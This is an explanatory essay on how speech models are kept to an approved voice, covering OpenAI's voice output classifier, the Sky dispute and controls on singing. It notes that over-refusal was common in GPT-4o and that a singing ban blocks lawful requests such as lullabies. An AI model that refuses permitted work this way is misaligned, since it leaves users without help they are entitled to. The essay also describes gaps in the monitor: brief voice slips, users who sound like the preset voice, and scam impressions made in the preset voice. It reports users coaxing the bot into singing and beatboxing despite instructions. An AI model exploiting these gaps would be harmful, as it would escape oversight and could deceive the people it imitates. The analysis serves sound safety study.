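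OpenAI needed a second rule, against unrequested changes in the manner of speaking, because a model can change its accent while still sounding like the same speaker. In OpenAI's example, a user asks about Mount Everest, and the model should answer in the voice it has been using, without adopting a Nepalese accent. A test on the blog minimaxir (2024) shows that the accent can also change without any cue from the user. With OpenAI's preset voice "alloy" selected, the output slipped into a country accent when the tester raised the temperature to 1.5. Temperature controls how readily a model picks less likely tokens, and the default in that test was 0.8. This is a single example, but it shows that selecting a preset voice doesn't guarantee that its accent will stay the same.

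The Model Spec allows a model to voice the characters in a story. In one of its examples, the model is speaking "in an old lady voice" when the user asks for more intelligent phrasing. The model should keep that voice, and switching to a male voice is an error.

The limit is what a human could do by modulating their voice. Extreme cases are clear: a deep-voiced actor can suggest a small child but can't produce a child's actual voice, whereas a speech-output model might be able to. In less extreme cases, it is unclear when a character voice becomes a different speaker. The limit also depends on which human is meant, since a gifted mimic can do far more than most people. The developer decides whether the model should have the range of the actor behind the preset voice or that of the best mimic alive.

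If a user asks for a weather forecast in the style of a famous politician, the identity rule allows the model to borrow the politician's catchphrases and rhythm as long as it keeps the preset actor's timbre, because the listener then hears an actor doing an impression. The rule prohibits the model from also moving its timbre towards the politician's, even if the result is funny.

Whether an impression does harm depends on the words, the person named and what the audience will believe. A forecast in a politician's cadence misleads nobody, but a fraudster could have the model say, in its preset voice, that it is calling on behalf of a named bank manager whom the victim may never have heard speak. Comparing voices would not catch this, so the developer also needs a rule against impersonation that takes those factors into account. The approved-voice rule is still necessary because it stops cases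 that the impersonation rule would allow.

A language learner might say a sentence and ask the model to repeat it in just the same way. That could mean with the same words, stress and rhythm, accent, or voice. The identity rule covers only the voice, which must be the model's preset one. The model can still reproduce the stress on "she" in "I never said *she* took it", because pace and tone are free to vary.

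This request is hard for the model because the answer should follow the user's recording in almost everything except timbre. Training examples for it would need to pair the user's recording with one of an actor reproducing the same delivery. Hearing the accent repeated could help a learner, but it could also sound like mockery, and neither the identity rule nor a rule against impersonation covers that.

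An English-speaking traveller may want live translation into Spanish in their own voice. The preset-voice rule prohibits this, arguably wrongly, since the traveller has asked for the copy and the listener is standing opposite and knows who is speaking. A rule against deceptive impersonation would allow it. GPT-Live can translate live, but in ChatGPT it does so in one of its predefined voices.

An exception based on consent would let the model translate the traveller's speech in the traveller's own voice. But when the listener answers in Spanish, translating the reply into English the same way would mean copying the voice of a second person, who may not have consented. The developer would need to get that person's consent too, or use a preset voice for the reply.

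### The dispute over "Sky"

The identity rule checks whether a model's speech matches an approved voice, not whether the voice should have been approved. In May 2024, a dispute arose over Sky, an approved voice that had been one of ChatGPT's five since September 2023. The voice became widely known when OpenAI used it to demonstrate GPT-4o on 13 May. Many listeners thought it sounded like Scarlett Johansson, who had voiced an AI companion in the 2013 film *Her*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted the single word "her" on the day of the demonstration.

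OpenAI withdrew Sky within a week and published an account of how it had chosen its voices. According to the account, casting professionals received more than 400 submissions from actors in 2023, and the company selected five people, who recorded in June and July. OpenAI maintained that Sky was the natural speaking voice of a different actress, whom it did not name to protect her privacy, and that AI voices should not deliberately mimic a celebrity's distinctive voice.

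In a statement on 20 May, Johansson said that Altman had asked her in September 2023 to voice ChatGPT and that she had declined. She said he contacted her agent again two days before the demonstration, but OpenAI presented the voice before they could speak. She wrote that her closest friends could not tell Sky from her, and that OpenAI reluctantly agreed to remove the voice after her lawyers asked how the company had made it. Altman replied that OpenAI had cast Sky's actress before approaching Johansson and never intended the voice to resemble hers. He apologised for not communicating better.

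The Washington Post reported a few days later that casting documents and early recordings supported OpenAI's account. The casting call did not specify a voice like Johansson's, the actress's natural voice in her first tests matched Sky, and the recordings were complete before Altman's first offer. This is good evidence that OpenAI did not hire a substitute after Johansson refused, but weaker evidence on whether a likeness to the film's voice influenced which candidate OpenAI chose, because a company can prefer such a voice without writing that in a casting call.

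At the request of the broadcaster NPR, an Arizona State University laboratory used speaker-similarity programs to compare Sky with recordings of about 600 actresses. The programs rated Johansson's voice closer to Sky than 98% of the others, but often rated Anne Hathaway's and Keri Russell's closer still. The top 2% of a group of 600 is about a dozen people. The measured similarity explains why so many listeners noticed a resemblance, but it can't show that OpenAI copied anybody.

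A program that checked Sky's output against the approved recording would have passed every sentence, since the actress was the approved speaker. Her consent to the use of her own voice also mattered. If resembling a celebrity were enough to get a voice removed, voice actors who happen to sound like one could lose work.

After Bette Midler declined to sing in a Ford commercial, Ford's advertising agency hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her. In *Midler v. Ford* (1988), a US federal appeals court held that deliberately imitating a famous singer's distinctive voice to sell a product can violate her rights, even if the recording contains none of her own singing. If OpenAI's account is right, Sky's case differs because the company cast its actress before approaching Johansson, and the actress spoke in her natural voice. Altman's two approaches to Johansson and his post made the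 comparison plausible.

Johansson did not sue at the time, so no court weighed these differences. The nine voices that ChatGPT offered from September 2024 did not include Sky. That same month, Meta introduced licensed celebrity voices for its assistant, including those of Judi Dench and John Cena. US senators introduced the NO FAKES Act, a bill on unauthorised digital copies of people's voices and appearance, in July 2024 and again in April 2025. A developer can reduce the risk of a similar dispute by comparing a voice with those of well-known people before approving it. In March 2024, two months before the dispute, OpenAI had recommended a list of prohibited voices to prevent the creation of any that sounded too much like prominent figures. Applying such a list would still require a numerical threshold for similarity.

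### Mimicry as a capability, and what a strict rule costs

Some researchers consider a model's inability to copy a requested voice a weakness. *VoiceAssistant-Eval*, an anonymous submission to the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, criticises earlier benchmarks for rarely testing this ability. It argues that personalisation matters for trust and sustained use, and that assistants in healthcare and elderly care need a familiar voice to give comfort. The paper assumes this and tests only models, so it provides no evidence on whether a copied voice comforts people.

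Its role-play task uses 100 characters, with three audio clips of each, averaging 9.3 seconds. The model hears a clip and a spoken question and has to answer in the character's style and voice. A language model judges the content, and other programs measure how natural the speech sounds and whether it matches the model's written answer. A speaker-recognition program called WeSpeaker then compares the output with the clip. The score for each answer is the product of the four results:

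Score = 100 × Q_content × Q_speech × Q_consistency × Q_speaker

Each Q is between 0 and 1. In the benchmark's other 12 tasks, Q_speaker is simply 1, so only role-play rewards copying. The table gives the results for five of the open models as percentages:

| Model | Content | Speech quality | Consistency | Speaker similarity | Role-play score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-Audio | 33.2 | 56.0 | 90.5 | 75.1 | 12.9 |
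| Step-Audio-2-mini | 12.7 | 76.0 | 93.4 | 72.6 | 6.8 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 21.8 | 64.0 | 74.8 | 59.7 | 6.5 |
| Kimi-Audio | 23.8 | 54.0 | 83.4 | 51.2 | 5.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 12.7 | 82.0 | 96.6 | 51.6 | 5.2 |

Four of the seven models in the published breakdown have similarity scores between 51 and 52. This suggests that a model scores about 51 without copying the character at all, and that Step-Audio's 75.1 reflects a real but partial imitation. The poor overall scores come mainly from the content, because the models were bad at staying in character.

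The formula lowers the score of a model that keeps to an approved voice. Multiplying Step-Audio's four averages gives 12.6, close to its published score. If its similarity fell to 51.7 and the other averages stayed the same, the result would be 8.7, almost a third lower. A developer who trained for a high score would therefore be training against the approved-voice rule. The formula also has no term for consent, so copying a voice has the same effect on the score whether or not the speaker agreed to it.

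GPT-4o-Audio had the highest role-play score, 13.7, but the breakdown by speaker similarity covers only open models. A large advantage in content could explain its score, so the score is not evidence that the model copied the characters' voices.

The benchmark paper is right that a strict rule has costs. For most users, the loss of personalisation is a matter of taste, since nine voices will not suit everyone. Businesses may want an assistant with its own voice, but in 2025 The Decoder reported that developers using OpenAI's speech models could choose only from preset voices. OpenAI has since added custom voices, with a consent recording required if the voice comes from a real person. The start-up Hume had already let people generate AI versions of their own voices with EVI 3, according to VentureBeat.

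Restricting a model to preset voices can do much more harm to people who have lost their speech. When OpenAI presented its Voice Engine in March 2024, it gave the example of a young patient with a brain tumour who could no longer speak fluently. Doctors recreated her voice from a video she had recorded for a school project. A conversational model limited to preset voices would give her fluent speech, but in a stranger's voice. She has a strong reason to want an exception, and she needs no one else's consent because the copied voice is her own.

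If a translation system uses one preset voice for everyone in a four-person meeting, listeners lose the easiest way of telling who said what and have to rely on names or a transcript. Partly to avoid this, Google announced a translation feature for its Meet video calls in May 2025 that keeps a voice like the original speaker's. Preset voices may also sound foreign, and OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-Live may have a non-native accent in certain languages. A developer could make speakers easier to tell apart without cloning anybody by giving each participant a different preset voice, but OpenAI's rule for GPT-4o allows only one selected voice for the whole conversation.

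## The classifier that checks the voice while the model speaks

Training makes departures from the preset voice rare but doesn't rule them out, so OpenAI added a voice output classifier to GPT-4o, a separate program that checks the speech as the model generates it. If the speaker doesn't match the selected preset voice, the classifier blocks the output and the conversation ends. Because the classifier is separate, an error in the model need not cause one in the classifier. For example, a cough may disrupt the model's turn-taking, but the classifier still checks for the same preset voice.

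### From generated speech to a block

OpenAI described the classifier in only a few sentences. Its task closely resembles speaker verification, a technique for deciding whether a recording contains a particular person's voice, which some telephone services use to authenticate callers. The right-hand column of the table is a reconstruction based on speaker verification, so OpenAI's classifier may work differently.

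| Step | Disclosed for GPT-4o | Likely reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting audio | The classifier runs on the stream of audio during generation | It takes the latest one to three seconds and moves forward in small steps |
| Reference | The chosen preset voice | A speaker embedding computed in advance from recordings of that voice |
| Score | Nothing | The cosine similarity between the reference and the embedding of the latest window |
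| Decision | The speaker does or doesn't match | A score below a threshold counts as a mismatch, perhaps only after several windows in a row |
| Response | The system blocks the output and ends the conversation | The server stops sending audio and tells the user's device to discard what it hasn't played |

OpenAI describes the comparison in two slightly different ways. It first says that the classifier detects voices outside the approved list, then that the classifier blocks any speaker other than the chosen preset. OpenAI's tests counted its other preset voices as deviations, which fits the second, stricter description.

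The score need not be a cosine similarity. Farhadipour, Marquenie and colleagues (2026), in *TidyVoice 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan*, the rules of a speaker-verification competition, accept any similarity score that allows a decision by threshold. They also define a more principled one, the log-likelihood ratio:

LLR(s) = log [ P(s | target speaker) / P(s | another speaker) ]

Here s is the stretch of speech under test. If the speech is 20 times as probable under the preset voice as under other voices, the log ratio is about 3.0, using natural logarithms. A log ratio of zero means the speech is equally probable under both. The word "classifier" fits this design, but it also fits a network trained specifically to recognise OpenAI's preset voices. OpenAI could have trained such a network, since it can generate as much speech in each of those voices as it likes.

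Comparing each window with a fixed reference is safer than comparing it with the previous window, because a voice can drift gradually. Suppose the alarm threshold is a similarity of 0.8 and a voice's embedding turns 10 degrees in the same direction with each window. Neighbouring windows always have a similarity of 0.98, so a program that compares them never raises an alarm. Similarity to the fixed reference falls to 0.77 after four windows, which does raise one.

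The threshold has to suit the embedding network. In *A Novel Automatic Framework for Speaker Drift Detection in Synthesized Speech*, Huang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested detection methods on 128 synthetic samples, half of which changed speaker, either abruptly or through a gradual cross-fade. Flagging a sample when the similarity between neighbouring segments fell below 0.9 gave at best an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 61.7%. Labelling every sample as drifted would have scored 66.7%. GPT-4o, given the same kind of similarity scores but no audio, reached 90.7%. The similarity scores evidently contained usable information that the fixed threshold missed, although 128 samples are too few for a precise comparison.

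### Window length, delay and error

A short window lets the program react quickly but gives it little speech to work with. Kang, Cho and Kim (2026) measured the effect in *Beyond Short Segments* using VoxCeleb1, a standard collection of celebrity recordings. They compared a strong conventional system with their own, which they trained on one-second clips. The table gives the equal error rates for both, the same measure used in the earlier tests of Moshi's hidden states.

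| Length of speech | Conventional system | System trained for short speech |
|---|---|---|
| Full recording | 0.97% | not reported |
| 3 seconds | 2.4% | 3.2% |
| 2 seconds | 5.2% | 4.2% |
| 1 second | 18.4% | 8.3% |

Most of the improvement on one-second clips came from training on short clips, which alone reduced the error rate to 10.3%. The rest came from a component that supplements the limited speech with typical speaker traits learned in training. The system did worse than the conventional one on three-second clips, so a developer has to choose the window length before training the checker. On a harder set of speaker pairs, the system's error rate was 14.6% at one second.

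A longer reference recording may reduce errors. *DAME* (2026) evaluated two standard networks on the main VoxCeleb1 test. Their error rates were 4.3% and 4.8% when one-second clips were compared with five-second references, and 1.0% and 1.1% on full recordings. This setup is closer to the output check, where a developer can record as much of a preset voice as it needs and only the generated speech has to be short. The studies used different systems, so the length of the reference may explain only part of the difference between their results.

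A formula from Huang and colleagues helps to explain why errors rise so steeply. They split speech into three segments and give an upper bound on the probability of a wrong decision:

P(error) ≤ 4 exp(−Δ² / 2σ²)

Here Δ is the distance from the threshold to the nearer of two average similarity scores, one for the same speaker and one for different speakers, and σ measures how widely the scores scatter. With averages of 0.8 and 0.4 and a threshold of 0.6, Δ is 0.2. The bound is then 0.13% if σ is 0.05, but 54% if σ is 0.1. Short windows increase the scatter because the score depends more on which sounds happen to fall in the window. The formula requires scores that rarely stray far from their average, as in a bell curve. The limit on variance that Huang and colleagues assume doesn't guarantee this.

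Even a low error rate per window becomes a problem over a whole conversation. If the model speaks for five minutes, the program checks 100 separate three-second windows. With independent errors at a rate of 2.4% per window, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.976¹⁰⁰, or 91%. Clean generated speech in a familiar voice should be much easier to check than celebrity recordings, but the developer would still need a more lenient threshold or a rule requiring several mismatches in a row. If errors were independent, the chance of three in a row would be 0.0014%. But errors on the same voice tend to cluster, so the real benefit would be smaller, and waiting for three separate windows takes nine seconds.

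How much of an imitation the user hears also depends on how far the server runs ahead of playback. Microsoft's documentation for the Realtime API, an interface for building voice applications, explains that the server produces audio faster than real time, so the user's device may hold audio that it hasn't yet played. Take a server that generates speech at three times playback speed and a checker with a two-second window. If the voice changes three seconds into the reply, the server finishes two seconds of speech in the wrong voice after about 1.7 seconds. Playback reaches the change at three seconds, which leaves time to block it. If the reply starts in the wrong voice, the user hears about 0.7 seconds before the window is full. (Both figures ignore the time needed for the check itself and for sending the audio.)

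A full-duplex model like Moshi can't run ahead in this way, because each 80-millisecond slice of its speech depends on the user's audio up to that moment. With the same two-second window, the user would hear the full two seconds before the check finished. The developer could hold back the audio until then, but a two-second delay would make GPT-4o's average response time of 320 milliseconds more than seven times as long. A fast, accurate check on short stretches of speech therefore matters much more for a full-duplex model than for a turn-based one.

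### Speech in other languages

Speaker embeddings are meant to ignore language, but they don't do so completely. Farhadipour and colleagues published results for a baseline system on recordings of volunteers who read sentences in more than one language. Its equal error rate depended on whether the languages in each pair of recordings matched:

| Pairs from the same speaker | Pairs from different speakers | Equal error rate |
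|---|---|---|
| Same language | Different languages | 0.88% |
| Different languages | Different languages | 1.79% |
| Same language | Same language | 2.97% |
| Different languages | Same language | 5.19% |

The system did best when a difference in language also meant a difference in speaker, and worst when the same speaker used different languages while different speakers shared one. A voice output classifier runs into this worst case if it uses an English reference and one threshold for every language. The threshold has to be lenient enough to accept the preset voice in Spanish, yet strict enough to reject a stranger speaking English.

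With a separate threshold for Spanish, the classifier would compare Spanish speech with the English reference, whether the speech came from the preset voice or an imitation. The row with 1.79% covers this case. The row with 2.97% covers the use of a Spanish reference. Either change should make the check more reliable than a single threshold.

Unfamiliar languages make the task harder still. The same baseline had an error rate of 9.1% when one recording in each pair was in a language from its training and the other was not, and 11.6% when neither was. Language seems to cause more of the loss in accuracy than the choice of speakers does. In *Disentangling Speaker and Language Effects in Cross-Lingual Speaker Verification for Iberian Languages*, Buitrago and Hernando (2026) tested the same bilingual speakers in both of their languages and found that differences between speakers explained only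 part of the decline.

Removing language information from the embeddings improves accuracy up to a point. *Simple Language Normalization Wins* (2026), an entry in the same competition, describes a system that deletes the directions in which embeddings vary with language. Accuracy improved up to about 30 deleted directions but was slightly worse at 50, because the later directions also contained information about the speaker. Another system in the entry still had error rates ranging from 0.75% for the easiest combination of languages to 5.18% for the hardest.

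Separate references for each language would be a more direct solution, but the developer would need many of them. The live translation model described in OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) speaks 13 languages, so each preset voice would need 13 references. An actor who speaks only English can't record most of them, so the developer would have to use generated speech instead, after checking by ear that it still sounds like the actor.

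### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI published its classifier's precision and recall on GPT-4o. Precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and recall is the share of real deviations that the classifier caught.

| Language of the conversation | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.96 | 1.0 |
| Other languages | 0.95 | 1.0 |

OpenAI said the classifier caught "100% of meaningful deviations from the system voice" and called the remaining risk minimal, but it didn't define "meaningful". If the company excluded clips in which the voice changed only slightly, the test omitted the cases a classifier is most likely to miss, and the 100% figure may partly reflect that exclusion.

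The test included clips in OpenAI's other preset voices, clips in which the model used a voice from the prompt, and various human recordings. Only the clips with a voice from the prompt reproduce the fault in the "No!" recording. A human recording or another preset is probably easier to detect, because the whole clip is in the wrong voice and that voice may be very different from the right one. OpenAI didn't publish how many clips of each kind it used.

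The sample size determines how much a perfect score proves. If the classifier misses a share p of deviations, the chance that it catches all n clips in a test is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If the classifier misses none of 100 clips, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3%. With 1,000 clips, the upper limit would be 0.3%. If only 20 of those 1,000 clips contained an imitation of the user, the upper limit for that kind of deviation would be about 14%. These limits assume that the clips are a random sample of the deviations that occur in use, but imitations that testers happened to notice and save may be more obvious than average.

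OpenAI's published figures don't show how quickly the classifier acts, because they describe performance "over a conversation" and a long deviation gives the classifier several chances. Suppose it detects 80% of the windows that contain an imitation, and an imitation lasts for five windows. If its errors are independent, it would miss all five only 0.03% of the time, so its recall for the conversation would round to 1.0. But it would miss the first window 20% of the time, and the user would then hear more of the copied voice.

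OpenAI acknowledged that the check may stop too many conversations in languages other than English. It called the unnecessary disconnections a problem of product quality and usability, and said it was working on them. It gave no cause, but an English reference would produce this pattern. A change of language lowers every speaker's similarity score, including the preset actor's, which causes more false alarms but no more missed deviations. The model's preset voice may also sound less like the actor in other languages, in which case some of the alarms would reflect a real change.

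These results are from August 2024 and don't apply to GPT-Live, whose full-duplex models may deviate at a different rate and leave less time for a check.

### False alarms when deviations are rare

A precision of 0.96 means that only 4% of the conversations the classifier ends are harmless, but only if deviations are as common in use as they were in the test. The calculation for rarer deviations starts with the classifier's false-alarm rate f, the share of harmless conversations that it ends.

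Let q be the share of test conversations with a deviation, R the recall and P the precision. The classifier correctly stops a share R × q of all conversations and wrongly stops f × (1 − q). Precision is the correct share divided by the sum of the two, and solving for f gives

f = R × q × (1 − P) / (P × (1 − q))

OpenAI didn't publish q or the number of conversations, so the table uses the published English figures for P and R with two invented test sets. It then applies each false-alarm rate to a million real conversations, assuming that one in 10,000 (also an invented figure) contains a deviation.

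| | Half of the test conversations deviate | 10% of the test conversations deviate |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | 4.2% | 0.46% |
| Deviating conversations stopped, per million | 100 | 100 |
| Harmless conversations stopped, per million | about 41,700 | about 4,600 |
| Precision in use | 0.24% | 2.1% |

In both cases, at least 97 out of 100 disconnections would be mistakes, even though the classifier caught every deviation. There are 9,999 harmless conversations for each deviating one, so even a small error rate among them produces many more false alarms than correct ones. An assistant that wrongly hung up on one conversation in 24 would soon annoy its users, so the higher false-alarm rate is less plausible for a released product, though the published figures don't exclude it.

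If half of the conversations in other languages also deviated, the false-alarm rate for those languages would be 5.3%, about a quarter higher than in English. This comparison is unreliable because OpenAI rounded the precision figures to two decimal places, and a different mix of clips in each language group could account for the whole gap. OpenAI's statement about excess disconnections is better evidence of a language problem than the difference between precision figures of 0.96 and 0.95.

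Whether so many false alarms are acceptable depends on what each kind of error costs. Farhadipour and colleagues rank systems by a cost function as well as by equal error rate. Adapted to the output check, it is

Cost = C_miss × m × q + C_alarm × f × (1 − q)

where m is the share of deviations that the classifier misses, and the two C terms are the costs of one missed deviation and one false alarm. With invented figures, a lenient threshold might miss 5% of deviations and wrongly stop 0.1% of harmless conversations, while a strict one might miss 0.1% and wrongly stop 4%. In a million conversations with 100 deviations, the strict threshold would prevent 4.9 more imitations but end about 39,000 more harmless conversations. It would be the better choice only if one missed imitation did more harm than about 8,000 needless disconnections.

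That could be true of a convincing copy used for fraud, but hardly of a second or two in the user's own voice, which is usually harmless, though unsettling. A developer could also make false alarms less disruptive instead of less frequent. For example, the system could discard the suspect sentence, generate it again and end the conversation only if the classifier flagged the new version too.

### What passes the check

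Like the approved-voice rule, the classifier doesn't catch an impression done in the preset voice, even if it is part of a scam. A speaker embedding doesn't show whom the model claims to be.

The check is also weak for users who naturally sound like the selected preset. If the threshold accepts 1% of strangers as the preset actor, the model could copy the voice of about one user in 100 without being detected. A threshold strict enough to exclude all these users would also reject the actor's own whispers and laughs. The copy would be less noticeable to these users because their voices already resemble the preset, but their relatives might still recognise it.

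The classifier can also miss very short slips. If the model speaks in the user's voice for half a second and then returns to the preset, the slip fills only a sixth of a three-second window, so the window's embedding will still mostly reflect the actor's voice. A one-second window would make the slip more prominent, but it would also bring the much higher error rates that Kang and colleagues found. Even when the classifier raises an alarm, it can only stop later speech, and the user will already have heard what the device played.

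### Audio-language models as judges

An audio-language model, which processes both words and sound, might catch some of what a speaker embedding misses. These models give text answers to questions about recordings, and researchers already use them to grade generated speech. *SpeakerSleuth* (Lee, Pyo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 of them could judge if a speaker's voice stayed the same through a conversation.

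Lee and colleagues took 606 English dialogues from television series, business meetings, studio recordings and synthetic conversations. From each dialogue, they selected five turns by one speaker and made three versions. They left one version unaltered. In the other two, they used voice-conversion software to change the voice in one turn while keeping the words and rhythm. The new voice was of the opposite gender in one version and a similar voice of the same gender in the other. The judges received the five turns and a reference recording of the speaker. The researchers also ran speaker-embedding programs on the same 1,818 cases.

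The main measure, balanced accuracy, gives equal weight to the unaltered and altered dialogues, so a judge that always answers "consistent" scores 50%. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the judges. ECAPA-TDNN, like WavLM, is a widely used network for computing speaker embeddings.

| Judge | Unaltered | Opposite gender | Similar voice | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
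| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.9 | 71.6 | 39.3 | 64.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.4 | 45.5 | 12.0 | 63.1 |
| GPT-4o-audio | 72.9 | 32.8 | 29.5 | 52.0 |
| WavLM, each turn against the other turns | 91.8 | 38.4 | 37.7 | 64.9 |
| WavLM, each turn against the reference | 79.3 | 32.2 | 32.6 | 55.9 |
| ECAPA-TDNN, each turn against the reference | 8.5 | 95.5 | 94.5 | 51.8 |

GPT-4o-audio did barely better than chance and missed two-thirds of the changes in the voice's gender. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the 12 models, missed most of the changes to a similar voice. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

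The embedding programs were no better overall, although comparing each turn with a reference is close to the reconstructed design of OpenAI's classifier. Much of the problem was the threshold, a similarity of at least 0.4 to the reference, which Lee and colleagues used for both networks. With ECAPA-TDNN, it flagged more than nine in ten unaltered dialogues, while with WavLM it missed about two-thirds of the altered ones. These results don't contradict OpenAI's claim of perfect recall, because its classifier has the easier task of recognising a few known voices in clean generated speech, and OpenAI could tune the threshold on those voices.

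Most audio-language models became worse at detecting changes in a speaker's voice when they were also given text from the conversation. When Lee and colleagues supplied the other participants' turns as text, GPT-4o-audio's accuracy in detecting changes of gender fell from 32.8% to 6.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's fell from 70.3% to 3.3%. The dialogues made sense as text, and the models tended to take this as evidence that the speaker was the same. A voice assistant that slips into the user's voice may give an equally coherent reply, so a judge given the whole conversation could miss a change that it would detect from the audio alone.

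Without the reference recording, many of the models also did worse, and GPT-4o-audio detected only 16.2% of the changes in speaker gender. Longer clips helped the three models that were best at comparing voices, just as they help conventional speaker verification.

Choosing between voices was far easier than deciding whether one voice was acceptable. When the judges had to pick which of three clips best matched the speaker's other turns, ECAPA-TDNN was right 99.2% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 81.5%, and GPT-4o-audio 40.7%, compared with 33.3% expected from guessing. A voice output classifier could therefore also flag speech that passes the ordinary threshold but is closer to the user's voice than to the preset. The developer would then have to compute a speaker embedding for every user, and these embeddings can be used to identify people.

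## Refusing to sing and blocking music

The voice output classifier doesn't stop GPT-4o from singing in the selected preset voice, so OpenAI added other controls. It trained the model to refuse requests for copyrighted content, adapted some text filters to audio conversations, and built filters that detect and block output containing music. For the limited alpha test of Advanced Voice Mode, it also instructed the model not to sing at all.

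### Five requests at bedtime

Suppose a parent asks a voice assistant for five things at a child's bedtime:

- the chorus of a current pop song, sung
- a traditional lullaby, sung
- a newly invented tune about the child's toy rabbit
- the melody of the pop song, hummed without words
- the lyrics of the pop song, recited as speech

A song usually has one copyright in the composition, meaning the melody and lyrics, and another in each recording. An assistant that sings the chorus in its preset voice copies the composition but not the recording. Humming copies only the melody and reciting copies only the lyrics, but both are protected. Anyone may sing a lullaby old enough to be out of copyright, and a newly made-up tune about a rabbit is free to use unless it happens to repeat an existing melody.

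A control that followed copyright exactly would therefore allow the lullaby and the rabbit tune and block the other three, leaving aside exceptions such as fair use, which can permit a short quotation.

### Trained refusals and text filters

Developers train a model to refuse by pairing requests for protected material with ideal answers that decline them. The model can then base its decision on the whole conversation, including the song's title and the user's purpose. In principle, it could handle all five bedtime requests correctly.

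To refuse a request for a copyrighted work, the model has to recognise the work. GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, so its training could not have taught it that a song released in 2024 was protected. It couldn't have memorised that song either, but a user could sing it and ask the model to repeat it. The model would then copy the song from the conversation, just as it can copy a voice it has only just heard. Training a model to refuse requests also does little to stop it from singing unasked.

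A model can also make the opposite error and refuse to sing a lullaby because the request resembles one for a pop song. OpenAI's general safety tests show that over-refusal was common in GPT-4o. When OpenAI converted its text tests to speech, the model avoided unsafe answers in 93% of cases, compared with 95% in text, and avoided needless refusals in 82%, compared with 81% in text. Both the refusals it learned in text and its tendency to refuse too much largely carried over to speech. These averages don't show results for song requests separately.

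A text filter checks only words. For other prohibited content, OpenAI runs its moderation program on a transcript of the conversation, and the adapted copyright filters probably work similarly. OpenAI hasn't explained how the filters recognise lyrics. One simple method is to look for runs of words that also appear in a stored lyric.

A lyrics filter that matches runs of five words has four runs to check in the invented line "the harbour lights are calling me home tonight". If the speech recogniser transcribes "calling" as "falling", all four contain the error and the filter finds no match. With runs of three words, three of the six still match, but one of them is "me home tonight", which could also come up in conversation. Singing makes such errors more likely, because singers stretch vowels and recognisers are trained mostly on speech.

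The filter should catch the recited pop lyrics and probably the sung chorus. It misses the hummed melody, which leaves no words in the transcript, and would miss the same melody with new words. It may also block lawful uses, such as a teacher quoting two lines to discuss a rhyme or a songwriter asking to hear their own published lyrics read back.

### Music detectors and the instruction not to sing

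A music detector checks whether audio contains music and doesn't need to identify the song. OpenAI hasn't described how its detector works, but such programs usually divide the audio into short windows and estimate the probability that each contains music. Useful clues include a steady beat, background instruments, and pitch that stays on one note before jumping to another. In ordinary speech, pitch glides almost continuously.

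Such a detector should stop the sung chorus without a list of songs, but for the same reason it also stops the lullaby and the rabbit tune. It would also block the starting note a choir member asks to hear. Recited lyrics pass because they are speech. Humming is harder to classify because it has a melody but no words or instruments, and whether the detector catches it depends on what the developer counted as music in training.

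Beatboxing is a similar borderline case, with a strong rhythm but almost no melody. Digital Trends reported that an alpha user got Advanced Voice Mode to beatbox on 30 July 2024, even though the system was not supposed to generate music.

The instruction not to sing is a sentence in the system message. According to Ars Technica's *Man tricks OpenAI’s voice bot into duet of The Beatles’ “Eleanor Rigby”* (2024), one leaked version read "Do not sing or hum". This wording covers the first four bedtime requests but not the recited lyrics. A developer can add or remove the instruction without retraining the model. However, the same network that might sing also has to follow the instruction. The instruction's influence may fade, as that of the style instructions did in the tests by Lin and colleagues.

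The instruction also applies only where the developer includes it, and companies that use OpenAI's models through its programming interface write their own instructions. One user posted a clip titled "gpt-4o sings a song" in *AI Audio Gone Wild gallery 2025*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum for audio made through that interface. The clip is anecdotal, but it is consistent with the view that the model could still sing.

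The table shows how each control would probably handle the five requests if it worked as intended.

| Request | Protected | Trained refusal | Text filter | Music detector | Instruction not to sing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pop chorus, sung | Yes | Stops it if the model recognises the song | Stops it if the transcript is accurate | Stops it | Stops it |
| Traditional lullaby | No | Allows it | Allows it | Stops it | Stops it |
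| New rabbit tune | No | Allows it | Allows it | Stops it | Stops it |
| Pop melody, hummed | Yes | Stops it if the model recognises the song | Misses it | May stop it | Stops it |
| Pop lyrics, recited | Yes | Stops it if the model recognises the song | Stops it | Misses it | Misses it |

If any one control can stop an answer, the combined system stops all five requests, including the two lawful ones. Adding a more accurate copyright filter wouldn't unblock the lullaby. To allow it, OpenAI would have to remove or relax the music detector and the instruction.

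OpenAI said it intended to track the effectiveness of the four controls, but it published no success rate for any of them. It did publish rates for a different refusal. An early version of GPT-4o correctly declined to identify a person by voice in 83% of cases, and the released version did so in 98%.

OpenAI's usual testing method would also have been a poor way to measure the controls on music, because it scored only the text of the model's answers. The company evaluated the audio itself only where a test required it, as with voice cloning. A sung chorus and a recited one have the same transcript, and a hummed melody may not appear in a transcript at all. Testing the music detector or the instruction not to sing requires a person to listen to the audio or a program to analyse it.

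### Why a singing ban is easier to enforce than a copyright rule

A tester can usually tell within seconds whether a model is singing, but deciding whether the song infringes copyright requires identifying the work, finding out when its authors died and who owns the rights, and checking for a licence. The answer can differ between countries and may depend on how much the model sang and for what purpose.

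A song's copyright status can change while its sound stays the same. A music publisher collected licence fees for "Happy Birthday to You" for decades, until a lawsuit settlement in 2016 put the song in the public domain in the United States. A copyright filter would have needed an update that year, but a music detector would not have.

A singing ban is simple, but it refuses many lawful requests. Suppose, hypothetically, that 300 of 1,000 singing requests are for protected songs. A perfectly enforced ban refuses all 1,000, including the 700 lawful ones. A copyright rule that catches 95% of the protected songs and wrongly refuses 10% of the lawful requests would let 15 protected songs through and refuse 70 lawful requests. The ban prevents 15 more infringements than this rule but refuses 630 more lawful requests, or 42 for each additional infringement prevented.

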